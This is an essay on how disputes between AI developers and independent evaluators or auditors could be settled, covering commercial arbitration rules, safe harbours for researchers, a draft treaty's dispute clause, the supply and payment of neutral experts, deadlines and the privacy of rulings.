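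Anthropic has offered Congress a draft bill under which, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. METR has never reported such a risk from Anthropic's models, and its reviews have agreed that the risk was low. Under such a law, all the published disagreements between METR and Anthropic so far would have stayed advisory.

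### Commercial arbitration, suspended researchers and a treaty

Developers and evaluators can agree to arbitration without a new law. JAMS, an American company that provides arbitrators and mediators, issued rules for AI disputes in 2024. The rules apply only if the parties adopt them, usually in a contract. Under these rules, when one side needs to inspect the other's AI system, only experts may do so, in a secure environment that the system's owner sets up, and they can't remove anything from it.

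JAMS designed the rules for commercial disputes, such as a customer's complaint that a model doesn't work as promised, but the inspection procedure would suit an argument over training logs quite well. Its weak point is that the owner sets up the environment, so an arbitrator would have to make sure it contained all the relevant logs. METR and Redwood found gaps in the first data they received about the Hugging Face attack.

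Many researchers test a developer's models through ordinary accounts, without a contract. If their tests look like misuse, the developer can suspend their accounts, and it also judges any complaints about the suspensions. Brundage and colleagues want companies and legislators to create "safe harbours" that protect good-faith testing from lawsuits and suspensions. To qualify, researchers would have to follow published testing rules, disclose flaws responsibly and not take or misuse sensitive information.

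Brundage and colleagues don't say who would decide, in a dispute, whether the researcher had met these conditions. If the company decided, the researcher would have clearer rules, but the company would still be the judge. An outside appeal with a binding ruling would suit these disputes, because they are about as small as the disputes over single posts that Meta's Oversight Board decides, and the decisions are about as easy to reverse.

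At the other extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop governments and companies from building AI far more capable than people. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a fifth of what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b. Article XI deals with disputes between member governments. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

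The council's members would therefore also be the parties to the most important disputes. Some decisions, such as approving transfers of chip-making equipment, would require the council's consensus, so either country could block them. Scher and colleagues defend the small council because it reflects who has power over AI and can change the rules quickly. That fits Gent and Shannon's finding that states obey rulings that match the balance of power, but a council of two has no neutral member to break a tie.

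The treaty has a clearer rule for missing evidence. If inspectors can't get enough assurance that a group of AI chips isn't doing banned work, the chips have to stay off, so an owner who stalls only prolongs the shutdown. In the AI evaluations of 2026, by contrast, a developer could usually release the model while the dispute continued. Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

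### Finding people who are qualified to rule

Any of these procedures would need neutrals who understand AI and don't depend on the companies, and very few people meet both requirements. Kalkar and colleagues cite research showing that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the companies' staff and contractors. The two groups often know each other socially and think about AI risks in similar ways. A developer might worry that a panel from this pool would exaggerate the danger, and a critic of the industry might worry that its members were friends with the developer's engineers.

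The pool of potential arbitrators is smaller still because many experts own shares in the companies they would judge. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. That may be acceptable in an audit team, where a lead auditor can check the work, but it is harder to accept in an arbitrator. Connecticut's pilot allows at most five approved IVOs, so no more than four could review the work of another, and all of them would be its competitors.

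Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, including graduate students, who already have many of the necessary skills. That would take time, but part of the shortage could be eased sooner because an arbitrator of access disputes doesn't need to be an AI expert. A retired judge with a technical adviser could probably decide whether a summary was an adequate substitute for a set of logs. The shortage is much more serious for panels that review findings, which is another practical reason to begin with access disputes.

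### Ruling without settled standards

The Illinois Act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". But Brundage and colleagues say no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist yet for auditing the most advanced AI systems. An arbitrator could therefore hear two competent experts, each applying a reasonable standard, and have no agreed basis for preferring one. The same problem arose with METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

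Kalkar and colleagues would start with criteria that evaluators can already measure and add others as the methods improve. The IVO would have to say where no reliable method exists. Their requirement for a written plan would also help an arbitrator, because it is much easier to decide whether an evaluator followed its plan than whether a model is safe. A ruling that the evaluator followed its plan would not establish that the plan was good.

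Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This test would be useful to run before making any verdict binding. If qualified auditors read the same file and disagreed about whether a model had crossed a threshold, the ruling would depend mostly on which auditor was chosen.

### Who chooses and pays the neutral

Illinois and California both let developers pay the people who check them, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. An auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to how banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings until the housing market collapsed.

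Their solution is a mandatory fund that developers would pay into. A separate administrator would choose and pay the IVO for each job. A company could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but couldn't pick a friendlier one. However, the administrator would also choose the panel that reviewed a disputed finding. If the panel exposed serious errors, it would embarrass the administrator who had hired the original IVO, so it would be safer for someone else to appoint the panel.

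Brundage and colleagues propose adding an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could inspect audits and revoke auditors' accreditation. To make it harder to capture, they want many of its board members to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and they want several governments to be able to appoint and remove board members. Creating it would require legislation. For now, most of the protection comes from contracts that the developer helps to write and from voluntary promises like the White House Accord.

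### Delay

Neither proposal gives the arbitrator a deadline, though Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to record the timing of their requests. The EU's outside appeals bodies for social media normally have 90 days, but even that would often be too long with one release every two months.

Deadlines for access decisions can be fairly short. Kalkar and colleagues base part of their procedure on Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets independent researchers get data from large platforms. A platform has 15 days to ask for a change to a data request, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide. Thirty days would be too long for an evaluation like SecureBio's, which had only four days. But an IVO that wrote its plan months before a release could get a ruling in time, because disputes over logs and staff interviews don't depend on the finished model.

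If the arbitrator misses the deadline, a default rule has to settle whether the evaluator can publish. The rule could let the evaluator publish on schedule and mark the finding as disputed. This would keep the developer from using the procedure to delay a warning, but the developer might then suffer for weeks from a criticism that the arbitrator later rejected. If the evaluator instead had to wait for the ruling, the developer could release the model before anyone read the warning. Publishing a mistaken criticism mostly costs the company money, which seems a good reason to let the evaluator publish when the warning is about a severe risk.

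### Private rulings on public risks

An arbitration agreement binds only the parties that sign it, but a wrong ruling about a dangerous model could harm people who did not sign. Arbitration is also usually private, so a developer and an evaluator might both be satisfied with a ruling while no one else knew they had disagreed.

Kalkar and colleagues' proposal only partly avoids this problem. Unresolved issues would stay in the assessment record, but the full record would go to the company and the oversight body. Regulators or courts could see it if the company had to take corrective action. The public would get a statement of the evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations, so a reader might learn that a model had passed but not that a panel had doubts about the test. Publishing each panel's opinion, with redactions approved by a neutral party, would solve most of the problem without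 exposing many secrets.

Another answer is to let private arbitrators settle disputes about logs, interviews and redactions, and to have an accountable public body make decisions about releases. The Illinois Act is a small step in this direction, since only the attorney general can sue under the Act when a developer skips an audit or breaks its own safety framework. But a resident alarmed by an audit couldn't sue under it, so if the attorney general chose not to, the developer would have the last word.
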